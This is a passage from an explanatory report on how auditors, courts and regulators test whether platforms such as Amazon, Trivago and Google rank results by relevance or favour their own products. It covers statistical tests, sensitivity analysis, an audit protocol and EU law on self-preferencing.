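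Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of 4.2 places also differs from the two places that Aguiar and colleagues found using Spotify data from the same year. Aguiar and colleagues divided the gap in streams by the whole drop in streams from one place to the next. Position itself causes about half of that drop, so only the other half shows how much less appealing the lower song was. Dividing by that half alone doubles their estimate to about four places, close to 4.2.

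### How far Amazon's e-books were out of place

Amazon promotes about 50 e-books a day on its Kindle Daily Deal page, including some it publishes itself. On 76 of these lists from April to July 2022, Amazon's own titles had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for other publishers' titles. Yet Amazon's titles sold an average of 63.7 copies, while the others averaged 138.9.

When Reimers and Waldfogel held price, star rating, number of reviews and the previous year's sales equal, Amazon's titles ranked 5.2 places too high. In the outcome-based test, Amazon's titles sold 50% fewer copies than other titles with the same rank and price. The two results are in the same direction, but the size of the outcome-based result is harder to establish.

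To convert the missing sales into a difference in rank, the researchers removed their estimate of what position itself contributes to sales. They then divided the effect of ownership on the logarithm of sales by the effect of the logarithm of rank:

e^(0.714 / 0.190) ≈ 42.9.

This calculation uses the logarithm of rank, so its result is a multiple. A title in second place should have been 42.9 times as far down, in 86th place, which on a list of 50 means last. But elsewhere in the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel call 42.9 a number of places. A note attributes that figure to a version of the calculation without logarithms, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if both versions gave 42.9. A drop of 42.9 places also makes little sense as an average, because it would move Amazon's titles from 17.5 to 60th place on a list of 50.

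Even as a multiple, the number is very sensitive to the estimated effect of position. The 0.190 is the total rank effect of about 0.456 minus 0.266 for the effect of position, and the 0.266 has a standard error of 0.106. The multiple would be about 11 if the effect of position were one standard error smaller, and about 4,900 if it were one standard error larger.

Reimers and Waldfogel's model of how Amazon weighed a title's appeal, price and ownership when ranking it is a better guide. It estimates that without the preference for Amazon's own titles, their average place would have been 41.1 instead of 17.5, a difference of 23.6 places. By this estimate, the conditioning-on-observables test missed more than three-quarters of the favouritism. The formula predicts such an underestimate when favoured items are worse than they look. However, the researchers say that their results illustrate the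 method more than they measure Amazon's actual bias, partly because of doubts about the sales data.

### What the outcome-based test assumes

An auditor who uses an outcome-based test no longer has to assume that she has seen everything that makes an item good, but she does have to assume that sales measure relevance. Like clicks and stated preferences, sales are an imperfect measure, because people may buy things they later regret. If shoppers return four of the ten Alder kettles sold in third place and none of the seven house kettles, they keep six Alders and seven house kettles, which would reverse the auditor's verdict. Amazon, which claims lower return rates for its own brands, could make this objection, and an auditor with the returns data could answer it by counting only the products that people kept.

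The test also requires position to affect sales of favoured items and other items in the same way, as Reimers and Waldfogel point out. Suppose Alder and the house kettle are equally relevant and would each sell 100 units a week in first place. In tenth place, Alder still sells 40 because some shoppers look for it by name, but the house kettle sells only 20. An auditor who compares them in tenth place will wrongly conclude that the shop ranked its own kettle too high.

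A gap that appears only far down the list may be a sign of this problem. On Spotify, the gap between songs by women and songs by men appeared only below tenth place. The curators may have favoured women in that part of the list, or songs by women may have lost more listeners when they ranked low.

Expedia ordered the hotels at random in 121,545 of the searches in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, so an auditor could use those searches to measure how quickly bookings fall with rank, separately for chains and for other hotels. If bookings fall faster for one group, she can correct for the difference.

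Jürgensmeier and Skiera add that the auditor must account for anything that affects sales but not rank and is more common among favoured items. If the kettle shop advertises its own brand on television, house kettles may sell well even when they are ranked higher than they deserve, which would hide the favouritism.

The auditor also has to trust the sales figures. Reimers and Waldfogel got theirs from Bookstat, a company that infers e-book sales from Amazon's sales rankings. Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited can borrow books instead of buying them, and almost all of Amazon's own titles are available this way, compared with only some other titles. It isn't clear whether Bookstat's figures separate loans from sales correctly. If they leave out loans, they undercount the readers of Amazon's titles and exaggerate the favouritism. If they count some loans as sales, they may understate it.

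Amazon's titles sold half as many copies as others with the same rank and price, so an undercount would explain the whole gap only if their true readership were twice the recorded figure. That would take one uncounted loan for every recorded sale, if the count for other publishers' titles was complete. An error that large isn't absurd, because Amazon's titles are cheap and nearly all available to borrow.

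### How much hidden quality it would take

That calculation is a simple case of sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong an unseen factor would have to be to erase a finding. In a conditioning-on-observables test, the spurious advantage from one hidden feature equals its effect on rank multiplied by the favoured items' lead in that feature. Suppose Amazon replies to Farronato and colleagues that its brands rank higher because shoppers return them less often, and that each percentage point fewer returns moves a product up half a place. Returns could explain the brands' whole 3.84-place advantage only if shoppers returned them 7.7 points less often than similar products. If the real difference was two points, returns would explain one of those places.

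Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a version in 2020 that works even if nobody can name the hidden feature. It describes the feature's strength by two numbers. One is the share of the variation in rank that the feature explains, and the other is the share of the variation in ownership that it explains, in both cases after accounting for the features the auditor can see. If the two shares are equal, the share needed to reduce the finding to zero is the robustness value:

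RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = t / √df.

Here t is the estimated advantage divided by its standard error, and df (the degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of items minus the number of features in the regression.

Take an audit of 400 kettles with 396 degrees of freedom, in which the advantage of house kettles is four times its standard error. Then f² = 16 / 396 ≈ 0.040, and

RV = ½ × (√(0.0016 + 0.1616) − 0.040) ≈ 0.18.

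A hidden feature would have to explain 18% of the remaining variation in both rank and ownership to account for the whole advantage. The auditor can judge whether this is realistic by calculating the same shares for a feature she can see. If star ratings explain 6% of the remaining variation in rank and 3% of that in ownership, a hidden feature that explained as much would account for only about a fifth of the advantage. To explain all of it, the shop would have to argue that she had missed a feature much more strongly related to rank and ownership than star ratings are.

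The advantage that Farronato and colleagues found is also about four times its standard error, but they had more than 220,000 degrees of freedom, so f is about 0.008 and the robustness value is about 0.8%. The figure is rough and may be too low, because the formula assumes ordinary standard errors and the researchers used ones that allow for similarities within each search. Even so, hidden quality could explain their finding far more easily than the kettle audit's, although chance is equally unlikely to explain either.

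Click and purchase rates could easily explain 0.8% of the variation in rank, since price, reviews and the other visible features together explained about 5% of the variation left after accounting for the search, advertising and Amazon's ownership. It is less obvious that click and purchase rates could explain 0.8% of the variation in ownership, which depends on how much more often people buy Amazon's brands than similar products. Amazon could calculate that from its own records.

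### Looking for the hidden quality

Some comparisons rule out most hidden differences in quality by keeping the product the same. Jürgensmeier and Skiera followed products as the default seller changed between Amazon and other merchants, and checked whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon was selling it. They found a significant advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, best-selling products in France, where it was 4.9%. They controlled for sales rank, which may have made a real advantage look smaller, because products sell more when they are easier to find. The test covers only who sells a product, so Amazon could pass it and still favour its own brands.

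Dendorfer and Seibel (2025), in *What's In the Box?*, compared the same 14,610 products on Amazon's American and Canadian sites. They looked at a box on product pages that recommends a similar item. Of the 13,978 products from other brands, 5.6% appeared in at least one such box in the United States, but none did in Canada. Amazon Basics products often appeared in both countries. Hidden quality is a poor explanation for this difference because a product's quality is the same in both countries. Amazon would have to argue that Canadians' tastes were different enough to make every one of the other brands' products unsuitable. But the box is only a small part of the site, and the comparison doesn't show whether Amazon's search results favoured its own brands.

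Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) later tested what shoppers thought of Amazon's brands by hiding them. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, they report that removing those brands would reduce consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay, by 5.4%. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices. According to another version of the abstract, shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose similar products and didn't search any harder.

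The researchers also used a model to estimate what would happen if Amazon moved its brands further down the results. They estimated that shoppers would not gain overall, because some of them particularly like these brands and benefit from finding them near the top. This suggests that at least part of the 3.84-place advantage may reflect something shoppers value that the regression left out. However, the estimate depends on the model because the experiment hid the brands instead of moving them down. Farronato and colleagues also disclose that Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after they completed the research.

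Other evidence is mixed. According to Dendorfer and Seibel, Lee and Musolff (2021) modelled Amazon's Buy Box and attributed most of its tilt towards Amazon to customers' real preference for Amazon as a seller. But Dendorfer and Seibel find no clear sign in their own data that Amazon Basics products sell better than products with similar prices and reviews. If Amazon Basics products had substantial hidden quality, one would expect them to sell better, especially if Amazon also gave them better positions. The estimate is imprecise, and Dendorfer and Seibel warn that it isn't evidence for or against self-preferencing.

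If only some shoppers prefer Amazon's brands, a ranking by relevance should place those brands high for those shoppers and lower for everyone else. An auditor could recruit people who have bought Amazon's brands repeatedly and people who have tried them and gone back to other brands. Both groups would run the same searches, and the auditor would compare where Amazon's brands appear. If Amazon's brands have the same advantage in both groups, a preference that only one group holds can't explain it.

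## What the platform's own records can show

Amazon could answer some of the remaining questions about hidden quality from its own records, which show how often shoppers return its brands' products and buy them again. A platform's records can also help an auditor choose a measure of relevance. If the kettle shop scores every kettle for relevance and then lists its own kettle above one with a higher score, it can't object that the auditor chose the wrong measure, because the shop chose it.

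As in Grimmelmann's test of honesty, the auditor still has to assume that the score records what the shop believed when it made the list. This assumption is usually easier to defend than one about star ratings, since a company is unlikely to spend years improving a score it considers meaningless.

Companies use "score" for both ranking scores and quality metrics. A ranking score is the number that sorts the list, so the list's order always matches it. A quality metric is a separate measure that staff use to judge how good a list is, so a list can do badly on it. An auditor learns most from a ranking score by looking at its inputs. If profit margin is one of them, the platform doesn't rank by relevance alone.

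A quality metric can also show how much relevance a company gave up. Suppose the shop tests two lists on similar groups of shoppers. The first produces 62 satisfied buyers and $300 of profit per thousand searches. The second, with the house kettle moved up, produces 60 satisfied buyers and $330. If the shop adopts the second list, it gives up two satisfied buyers per thousand searches for $30 more profit. An outsider would struggle to detect a difference that small.

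Internal measures have their own weaknesses. The shop may count a buyer as satisfied if she doesn't return the kettle within 30 days, which would include people who disliked it and never got round to sending it back. Companies also tend to have several metrics that can disagree. Suppose the shop has five, and it makes a change that has no real effect. If chance alone moves each metric up or down independently, the probability that at least one goes up is

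1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%.

A manager who wants a change and a critic who opposes it will almost always find metrics to support their positions with equal ease. The best metric to rely on is therefore one the company committed to before the change, for example by setting targets with it.

### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago, a site that compares hotel prices, told Australian television viewers that it would help them find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, it displayed one booking site's offer in large green type and a few others in smaller type beside it. Booking sites paid Trivago each time someone clicked on their offers. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued, and Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court found in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) that Trivago had misled consumers.

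Each side called a computer scientist who had examined Trivago's algorithm. The algorithm gave every offer a composite score, and the offer with the highest score got the green position. The score depended mainly on the price of the room and the payment per click. Trivago also hid any offer whose payment was too low, so the cheapest offer for a room might not appear.

The experts had data for four cities on three dates. They agreed that, when hidden offers were counted, the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. Their other figures show how much more the top offer cost than the cheapest one.

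| Price of the top offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| The same | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% higher | 29.9% |
| 1–5% higher | 16.2% |
| 5–10% higher | 9.4% |
| More than 10% higher | 11.3% |

In almost half of the listings where the top offer wasn't the cheapest, the price difference was no more than $2 on a $200 room. But in about one listing in nine, the difference was more than $20. In 95.9% of the listings where the top offer wasn't the cheapest, its booking site paid more per click than the site with the cheapest offer.

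The experts disagreed about how important the payment was, even though they had the same data and agreed on how the algorithm worked.

| Relative importance | Bajanov, for the ACCC | Parkes, for Trivago |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the room | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |

Bajanov had asked what distinguished winning offers from losing ones, while Parkes had asked what would happen if an offer's price or payment changed. Suppose three sites offer a room for $200, $201 and $202 and pay Trivago $1, $2 and $3 per click, and that an offer's score is five times the payment minus the price. The scores are −195, −191 and −187, so the most expensive offer wins because its site pays the most. By Bajanov's method, payment explains the result. But if the winner raised its price to $210, its score would fall to −195 and it would lose, so by Parkes's method, price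 matters a great deal.

Parkes compared this to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody would visit an overpriced one. A statistician might therefore conclude that renters care about natural light and not about price. His point is sound, but Moshinsky noted that it explains less when the top offer costs much more than the cheapest. Moshinsky didn't have to choose between the methods, because payment was "a very significant factor" even by Parkes's figures. Access to the algorithm settled what it did, but not how to measure the importance of each input.

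Trivago also argued that its top offers might be better in other ways. Parkes searched the site on three days in 2019 and found 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest. In 87% of them, the two offers also differed in features such as free cancellation or breakfast, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer. The algorithm didn't use these features, so Parkes inferred that the payments carried information about quality. A booking site can afford to pay more per click if more of its visitors book, and more of them may book because the offer is better.

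Payments also depend on how much a site earns from each booking, which weakens this argument. If 10% of one site's visitors book and it earns $20 from each booking, a click is worth $2 to it. If 5% of another site's visitors book and it earns $50 from each booking, a click is worth $2.50. The second site can outbid the first even though its visitors are half as likely to book. Moshinsky rejected Parkes's inference because neither expert knew how the sites set their bids. He added that Parkes hadn't estimated what the extra features were worth to travellers and had left out the offers that Trivago hid.

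Trivago also made an argument about quality, based on the "landing page score" its algorithm used to adjust each payment. The company described this score as a measure of how good the booking site's page was for users. But Trivago called none of its staff to explain how it calculated the score, and Moshinsky refused to assume that it measured what Trivago said it did. The name a platform gives an internal measure doesn't prove that the measure is valid, and the same applies to an auditor's measure.

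Trivago's records also helped establish what its page conveyed to users. Over 13 months, people clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions, while the panel containing further deals was visible in only 4.7 million. The court took this as evidence that users saw the green offer as the best one, either because it was the cheapest or had some other advantage. That claim was specific enough to test against an algorithm. If Trivago had promised only "great hotels", the same evidence about payments would have been much harder to use. Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020, and the court later ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

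### What Amazon called a defect

The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 for illegally maintaining monopolies. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) quotes many internal documents, but it is an accusation, and no trial has yet tested the quotations. The court let the FTC's claims proceed in 2024 and by 2025 had scheduled the trial for February 2027.

Fortune (2023) reports that Amazon's staff called an advert a "defect" if it was irrelevant or only marginally relevant to a search. The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told his executives to "accept more defects" because the company could make billions from advertising despite serving its customers worse. It also alleges that another executive circulated examples, including an advert for buck urine as the first sponsored result for "water bottles".

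If the allegation is accurate, these adverts were defects under Amazon's own definition of relevance, so Amazon couldn't complain that the FTC had imposed a definition from outside. The quoted instruction doesn't show how much relevance declined, though. Suppose each page has two adverts and 10% of adverts are defects, an average of 0.2 defects per page. If each page later has ten adverts and 5% are defects, the average rises to 0.5. The number of defects per page has more than doubled, even though a smaller share of adverts are defects. This matters because the FTC claims that the number of adverts on a mobile search increased fivefold in one year. To work out the harm to shoppers, an auditor would also need to know which unpaid results the adverts displaced.

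The alleged findings about purchases are more informative. According to the FTC, an internal study found that more advertising "decreases purchase rates and increases search abandonment". It also cites press reports that Amazon's engineers found slightly fewer customers bought something in the short term when adverts were prominent. These findings suggest that the adverts made it at least slightly harder for people to find what they wanted. The public version of the complaint blacks out many of the figures that would show the size of such effects, including how much more the advertised products cost than the unpaid results next to them.

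Amazon's spokesman, Doyle, told Courthouse News that the claim about defects was "grossly misleading and taken out of context". That objection is hard to assess without the full documents, but selective quotation can seriously mislead. Suppose a company runs 200 tests of changes that make no real difference to its customers. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten tests will appear to show an effect, and about five of those effects will look harmful. A lawyer who quotes only those five will make the company look careless or worse, even if every quotation is accurate. To judge the company fairly, a reader would need the results of all 200 tests and a list of the changes it adopted.

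The complaint also directly alleges self-preferencing. Amazon's site had an "expert recommendation" box showing products that outside reviewers had recommended. After Amazon bought Ring, a maker of video doorbells, Ring's staff complained that the box recommended competing doorbells. The FTC alleges that Amazon then blocked particular competitors from the box. It also alleges that, where Amazon sold a product of its own, it decided to show the box only if the box included that product. A search for "tablets" would therefore produce no expert recommendation unless the experts had recommended a Kindle.

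Such a rule would fail an invariance test without an experiment, because the same reviewers' advice would appear or disappear depending on who owned the product they preferred. If Amazon said it distrusted reviewers who overlooked its products, it would have to explain why it trusted the same reviewers about products it didn't compete with.

The head of Amazon's search team at the time reportedly opposed the change, telling colleagues that he was wary of any step that might seem to "stack the deck" for Amazon. His objection suggests that some people at Amazon thought the change was bad for customers. It doesn't establish what the company believed, because the colleagues who overruled him may have sincerely disagreed. An auditor judging whether a ranking was honest has to decide whose opinion counts, and the people who approved the change are usually a better guide than those who opposed it.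 The allegation is also about a recommendation box, so it is weak evidence about the 3.84-place advantage that Farronato and colleagues found in Amazon's search results.

### Google's quality score and its revenue

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), in a case brought by the US government, that Google had unlawfully monopolized general search and the text adverts that go with it. The ruling concerned exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, as the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) explains. The court did not decide whether Google ranked pages by relevance, but the case produced evidence about how Google measures quality.

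Google pays people to grade its search results and combines their grades into a score for "information satisfaction", or IS. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* quotes a court filing in which Google said that it sets annual goals for improving search quality "as measured by IS score". Because Google has used the score to manage its search engine and to defend it in court, it would have trouble dismissing the score if an auditor found that the company had knowingly launched a change that lowered it.

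Google's internal score relies on human judges, as many auditors' measures do, so Google can't easily object to outside measures by claiming that people can't judge relevance. It can still claim that its judges are better trained or have better instructions. That would be a reason to give an auditor those instructions, or to have Google's raters grade the disputed results without knowing which company owns them.

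An average score can hide favouritism that affects only a few searches. Suppose Google promotes one of its own services in 1% of searches and thereby lowers the quality of those results by ten points. The average over all searches falls by only

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points.

Google could truthfully report that overall quality had hardly changed, or even risen, if improvements elsewhere added more than 0.1 points to the overall score. So an auditor should ask for the score on the affected searches. If Google also trains its ranking system on the raters' grades, she would need new grades that weren't used in training, for the same reason that a language model shouldn't be used to grade a ranker trained to copy it.

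The court also noted an internal study which found that Google could lower the quality of its search engine without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. The study appears to be the 2020 experiment in which Google made its results worse for three months. The court treated the finding as evidence of monopoly power, since customers with good alternatives would be expected to leave.

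The study shows that Google could afford to rank less well, but it doesn't show that Google did so outside the experiment. It also suggests that growing revenue, like a growing number of searches, is weak evidence that a platform's results are relevant.

An auditor could use this kind of experiment to check other measures. Suppose a survey gives Google's ordinary results 4.1 out of 5 and the deliberately worsened results 4.0, with a margin of error of 0.2. The survey can't reliably detect that drop in quality, so equal ratings for two other versions of the page would be weak evidence that they are equally good. But if the share of people who repeat their search rises from 20% to 26%, repeated searches may be a useful warning sign. Platforms are much better placed than outsiders to run such checks, because they can make the results worse by a known amount.

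### Haupt's protocol

The three cases depend on records that the companies made for their own purposes. In January 2026, Haupt proposed a procedure for a platform to collect evidence specifically to show that it doesn't favour its own products. Under this procedure, ownership can affect a product's rank only by changing how well the platform predicts the product will do. If shoppers buy more of a shop's own-brand kettles because they trust its returns policy, the shop can rank those kettles higher, but it can't add a further bonus because it owns them.

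For every search, the platform logs its ranking rule, its prediction model, and the outcome it predicted for each item in each position. It also logs which features entered the ranking directly, which items the platform owned, and what the shopper did. The audit then has three steps.

1. The platform screens the features that enter its ranking rule directly. If a feature is closely associated with ownership, as "shipped by the shop" may be, the rule could use it as a disguised bonus. Such a feature may help to predict sales but may not enter the rule itself. The platform publishes in advance how strong an association it will allow.

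2. It calibrates its predictions on a small share of traffic, for example 0.01%, where it orders items at random with known probabilities. Ordinary sales records mix the appeal of an item with the effect of its position, because the platform puts the items it likes best at the top. Random ordering separates the two. If the model predicts that house kettles in third place will sell 20 units per thousand views, they should sell about 20 there in the randomized searches. If they sell only 15, the model overrates them.

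3. It checks that the declared rule, using the calibrated predictions, accounts for the rankings in the rest of the traffic. Once the predictions and the competing items are held equal, ownership should make no further difference. Suppose a house kettle and a rival have identical predictions in 10,000 searches. The house kettle should rank higher in about 5,000 of them, with a standard error of 50. If it ranks higher in 5,600, the platform has favoured it.

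Haupt prefers randomization, but where a platform can't randomize, he would let it use natural experiments, such as a policy change that affected rank and could affect sales only through rank.

The protocol improves on ordinary outcome-based tests because it doesn't have to assume that position affects favoured items and others equally. Haupt's model makes a separate prediction for each position. Suppose the shop predicts these sales per thousand views:

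| Kettle | In first place | In second place |
|---|---|---|
| House | 30 | 15 |
| Alder | 28 | 20 |

The shop expects to sell 30 + 20 = 50 kettles with the house kettle first, and 28 + 15 = 43 with Alder first. A shop that wants to maximize sales should therefore put its own kettle first. Someone who compared the two kettles' sales only in second place would see Alder selling more and suspect favouritism.

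The randomized share of searches could be too small. Suppose other kettles sell 20 units per thousand views in third place, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting that its own kettles sell 22. It needs about 80,000 randomized views of each group in that position, or 160,000 randomized searches. If 0.01% of searches are randomized, that takes 1.6 billion kettle searches. A large platform could combine data on thousands of products, but it would have to assume that position affects their sales in similar ways. It could also randomize more searches, but then more people would see a badly ordered page.

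A lack of data would also make the audit easier to pass. In the third step, the platform has to report that a statistical test could not reject its declared rule, and a test with little data would rarely reject any rule. Regulators would therefore need to specify the smallest bias the test must be able to detect. They might also want to set the limit on features associated with ownership rather than leave it to the platform, which could choose a generous one.

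Even a platform that passed a demanding version of the audit might not rank by relevance. Haupt uses clicks or purchases as the outcome, though he allows any user action. A shop that ranked purely by predicted clicks could therefore pass while promoting kettles with misleading photographs, as long as it promoted other companies' misleadingly photographed kettles as readily as its own. An auditor could require a better outcome, such as a purchase that the customer keeps and later calls a good choice. The protocol would work much the same, but someone would first have to justify the choice of outcome.

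The protocol also tests for favouritism based on ownership, but a platform may favour items for other reasons. It could use profit margin directly in its ranking rule and still pass if margin had little association with ownership. For example, a site like Trivago could rank offers by payment per click and pass, as long as the payments were not closely related to which booking sites its parent company owned. To test the full relevance claim, an auditor would have to apply the same standard to commissions and other payments.

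Past favouritism can influence the predictions too. If the house kettle has been first for years, it probably has more reviews than Alder, and those reviews may lead shoppers to buy it even when it appears in third place. Randomizing the order for one search removes the effect of today's position but not of the reviews. The prediction would be accurate, but the shop could keep ranking its kettle first because of an advantage the shop once gave it unfairly. Haupt acknowledges that the platform's earlier decisions can affect both a product's features and its sales. An auditor might randomize how some new products rank from the day they go on sale, so that own-brand kettles and others start with the same exposure.

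### Who gets to see the records

Courts can order companies to hand over documents, but most auditors never go to court. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to get data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site. Since October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, they have also been able to apply for data that isn't public.

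A researcher applies for non-public data through a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters (Ireland for Google and Meta). She must belong to a research organization, disclose her funding, explain why she needs the data and show that she can keep it secure. If the regulator approves her, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it does ask, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

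Researchers may request data that the rules illustrate with examples, including recommendation data and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users. These records could show whether a platform knowingly adopted a less relevant ranking. However, researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU and what platforms do about them. Misinformation and harm to children easily qualify. A researcher studying whether a shop ranks its own kettles too high would probably have to present the project as research on consumer protection, which the Act includes among the fundamental rights at risk. A platform could also object that its ranking formula is a trade secret, though that objection would be harder to make about whether a test raised or lowered satisfaction.

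The Act separately requires these large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. They focused on how auditors checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. They found that auditors used inconsistent methods for the same requirements and often lacked technical depth when assessing AI systems.

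The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. The standard calls for them to inspect documents and samples of code, interview staff, watch procedures, get confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods suit accounting systems, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender system changes with its users and its data. If an auditor reads the shop's policy of ranking by relevance and an engineer confirms it, the auditor has established that the policy exists, but not that the house kettle should rank first.

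A platform's explanations of its own system can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be checking the system against an inaccurate description of it. Solarova and colleagues also warn that auditors may depend financially on the companies they assess.

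Solarova and colleagues recommend that official auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds, as academic auditors do with sock puppets. This would reveal behaviour that documents and interviews miss, but it would show only the ranked list, not what the platform predicted or which alternatives it tested. The official auditors also weren't asked to test whether the platform ranks by relevance. The rules on recommender systems that Solarova and colleagues studied concern transparency and users' choices, and a platform could describe a profit-driven ranking clearly enough to comply.

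A platform's records may cover only part of what users see. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) pointed out that YouTube recommends content through at least six features, including its home page, search results and autoplay, each developed separately. A good result for the home page is therefore weak evidence about search. Meßmer and Degeling also warned of "audit-washing", in which companies use superficial audits to make their practices look legitimate.

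Official auditors are already allowed to repeat a platform's procedures, so they could run the ranking system twice on the same searches, changing only the data that identifies the platform's own products. This includes the ownership label and features that reveal ownership indirectly, such as the warehouse a product ships from. If the platform's own kettle falls from first place to third when the data attributes it to another company, ownership affects the rank. The auditors would then check whether the fall matches a real difference in how shoppers respond to the brand.

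## Who has to prove the measure right

An official auditor may never run that check, and if she does, the platform may dispute how she measured shoppers' response. A court or regulator still has to decide the case, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Suppose a court won't accept either side's case about the kettle shop unless it is at least 75% sure. On the original figures, the relevance claim had a 41% probability of being true after the audit, and a 59% probability of being false. Neither reaches 75%, so the shop wins if the accuser has to show that the house kettles were less relevant than the kettles below them, and loses if the shop has to show that its list follows relevance.

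European law has placed more of the burden on Google over the past decade, but it has also changed what Google has to prove.

### Google Shopping

A comparison shopping service collects offers for a product from many merchants so that users can compare them. Google has one and also runs the search engine through which many people find competing services. Kirkwood (2026) recounts in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* that in 2010 the European Commission brought a competition case over how Google displayed its own services, and in 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its comparison shopping service.

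According to the Commission's account, quoted by Peitz (2022) in *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA*, Google displayed its own shopping results with pictures and other extras at the top of the page or in a reserved space on the right. They appeared above the results that "Google's generic search algorithms consider most relevant". Those algorithms ranked competing services but not Google's own, and even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average only on page four.

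The Commission therefore didn't need its own measure of relevance. It compared how Google treated two groups of services, and the comparison would have had the same result even if Google's shopping results had been excellent. When the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the decision in November 2021, the Commission said that Google had given its service prominence "irrespective of how good or relevant it was", according to EU Reporter's *Antitrust*.

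Google argued that it had designed its product results to give people better answers, and that technical constraints prevented it from treating competitors the same way. The General Court accepted that the designs might be improvements in themselves, but held that this didn't justify unequal treatment. A competitor's results could never get the same position and display, however relevant they were.

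The kettle shop would fail the same test if it reserved first place for its house kettle and ranked only the others by a formula. An auditor could establish this from the shop's code, without asking shoppers anything. But if the house kettle was the best answer in 70 of every 100 searches, the rule would put the wrong kettle first in only 30. Unequal treatment therefore shows that the shop didn't let other kettles compete for first place, but not how often shoppers got a worse list.

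Google's generic algorithms were also an imperfect measure of relevance, because Google had built them to rank web pages, and a box of products with pictures and prices isn't an ordinary web page. This could explain why Google's product results bypassed those algorithms, but not why competitors' product results couldn't.

The Commission's fact sheet, which RELAYTO reproduces, also reports that traffic to certain competing sites suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, 92% in Germany and 80% in France after Google's algorithms demoted them. These figures are good evidence that position affects traffic. They don't show that users lost something they would have preferred, because demoting a useless site would also reduce its traffic.

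The US Federal Trade Commission had closed its investigation in 2013 after looking at Google's purpose instead. Both authorities could have been right about the facts, since a new box can please most users and still shut out competitors. An English court took a third approach when the map site Streetmap sued Google for prominently displaying Google's own maps. Streetmap lost in 2016 because the judge wasn't persuaded that the display had appreciably affected competition between online maps.

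In September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's last appeal in *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)*. According to Kirkwood, the court confirmed that self-preferencing can be an abuse of dominance if it restricts competition on the merits. The Commission must therefore still prove a good deal in any later competition case. *Antitrust Unchained*, a critical paper from ICLE, the Google-funded centre that also defended Google's map box, stresses that the General Court relied on the particular circumstances of a search engine and did not create a general offence of self-preferencing.

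### What the Digital Markets Act asks a platform to show

The Digital Markets Act relieves the Commission of much of this work. It applies to gatekeepers, large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and their customers. The Commission designated Alphabet, Google's parent company, in September 2023, and its obligations under the Act have applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024.

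Under Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper "shall not treat more favourably, in ranking" its own products and services than similar ones from others. It must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. For search engines, the Act defines ranking as "the relevance given to search results". Under this definition, the search engine assigns relevance, so the Commission can examine how Google assigns it without finding out how relevant each result really is. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, extend ranking to every form of relative prominence, including pictures and links.

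Article 8(1) requires the gatekeeper to ensure and demonstrate compliance. The Act leaves open how much it helps a gatekeeper to show that its own service is better.

Peitz, an economist at the University of Mannheim, thinks that a platform may legitimately treat two offers differently if they differ in quality or in how well they suit the user. In his example, Amazon produces evidence that customers typically prefer products from sellers who use its shipping service. He asks how far such evidence would justify giving those sellers the Buy Box, and suggests that the Commission should tell platforms what kind of evidence it would accept.

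Peitz also notes that the Act excludes the efficiency defence available in competition law. The kettle shop could perhaps argue that it isn't favouring its own kettle, which ranks first because shoppers return it less often. But it couldn't admit favouring the kettle and defend this by arguing that the extra profit pays for free delivery. German competition law has a similar rule for the largest platforms but lets them justify their conduct case by case, including on grounds of efficiency.

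The competition lawyer Höppner (2024) reads the Act more strictly in *Self-Preferencing in Online Search under Article 6(5) DMA*. He argues that it has no exception for objectively justified favouritism, and that Google may show its own separate services on the results page only if similar services get an equal opportunity. Both writers have connections to the dispute. Höppner's book grew out of an opinion for idealo, a price comparison company, and he has represented complainants in Google Shopping. Google, several other technology companies and the Commission supported the project that includes Peitz's paper.

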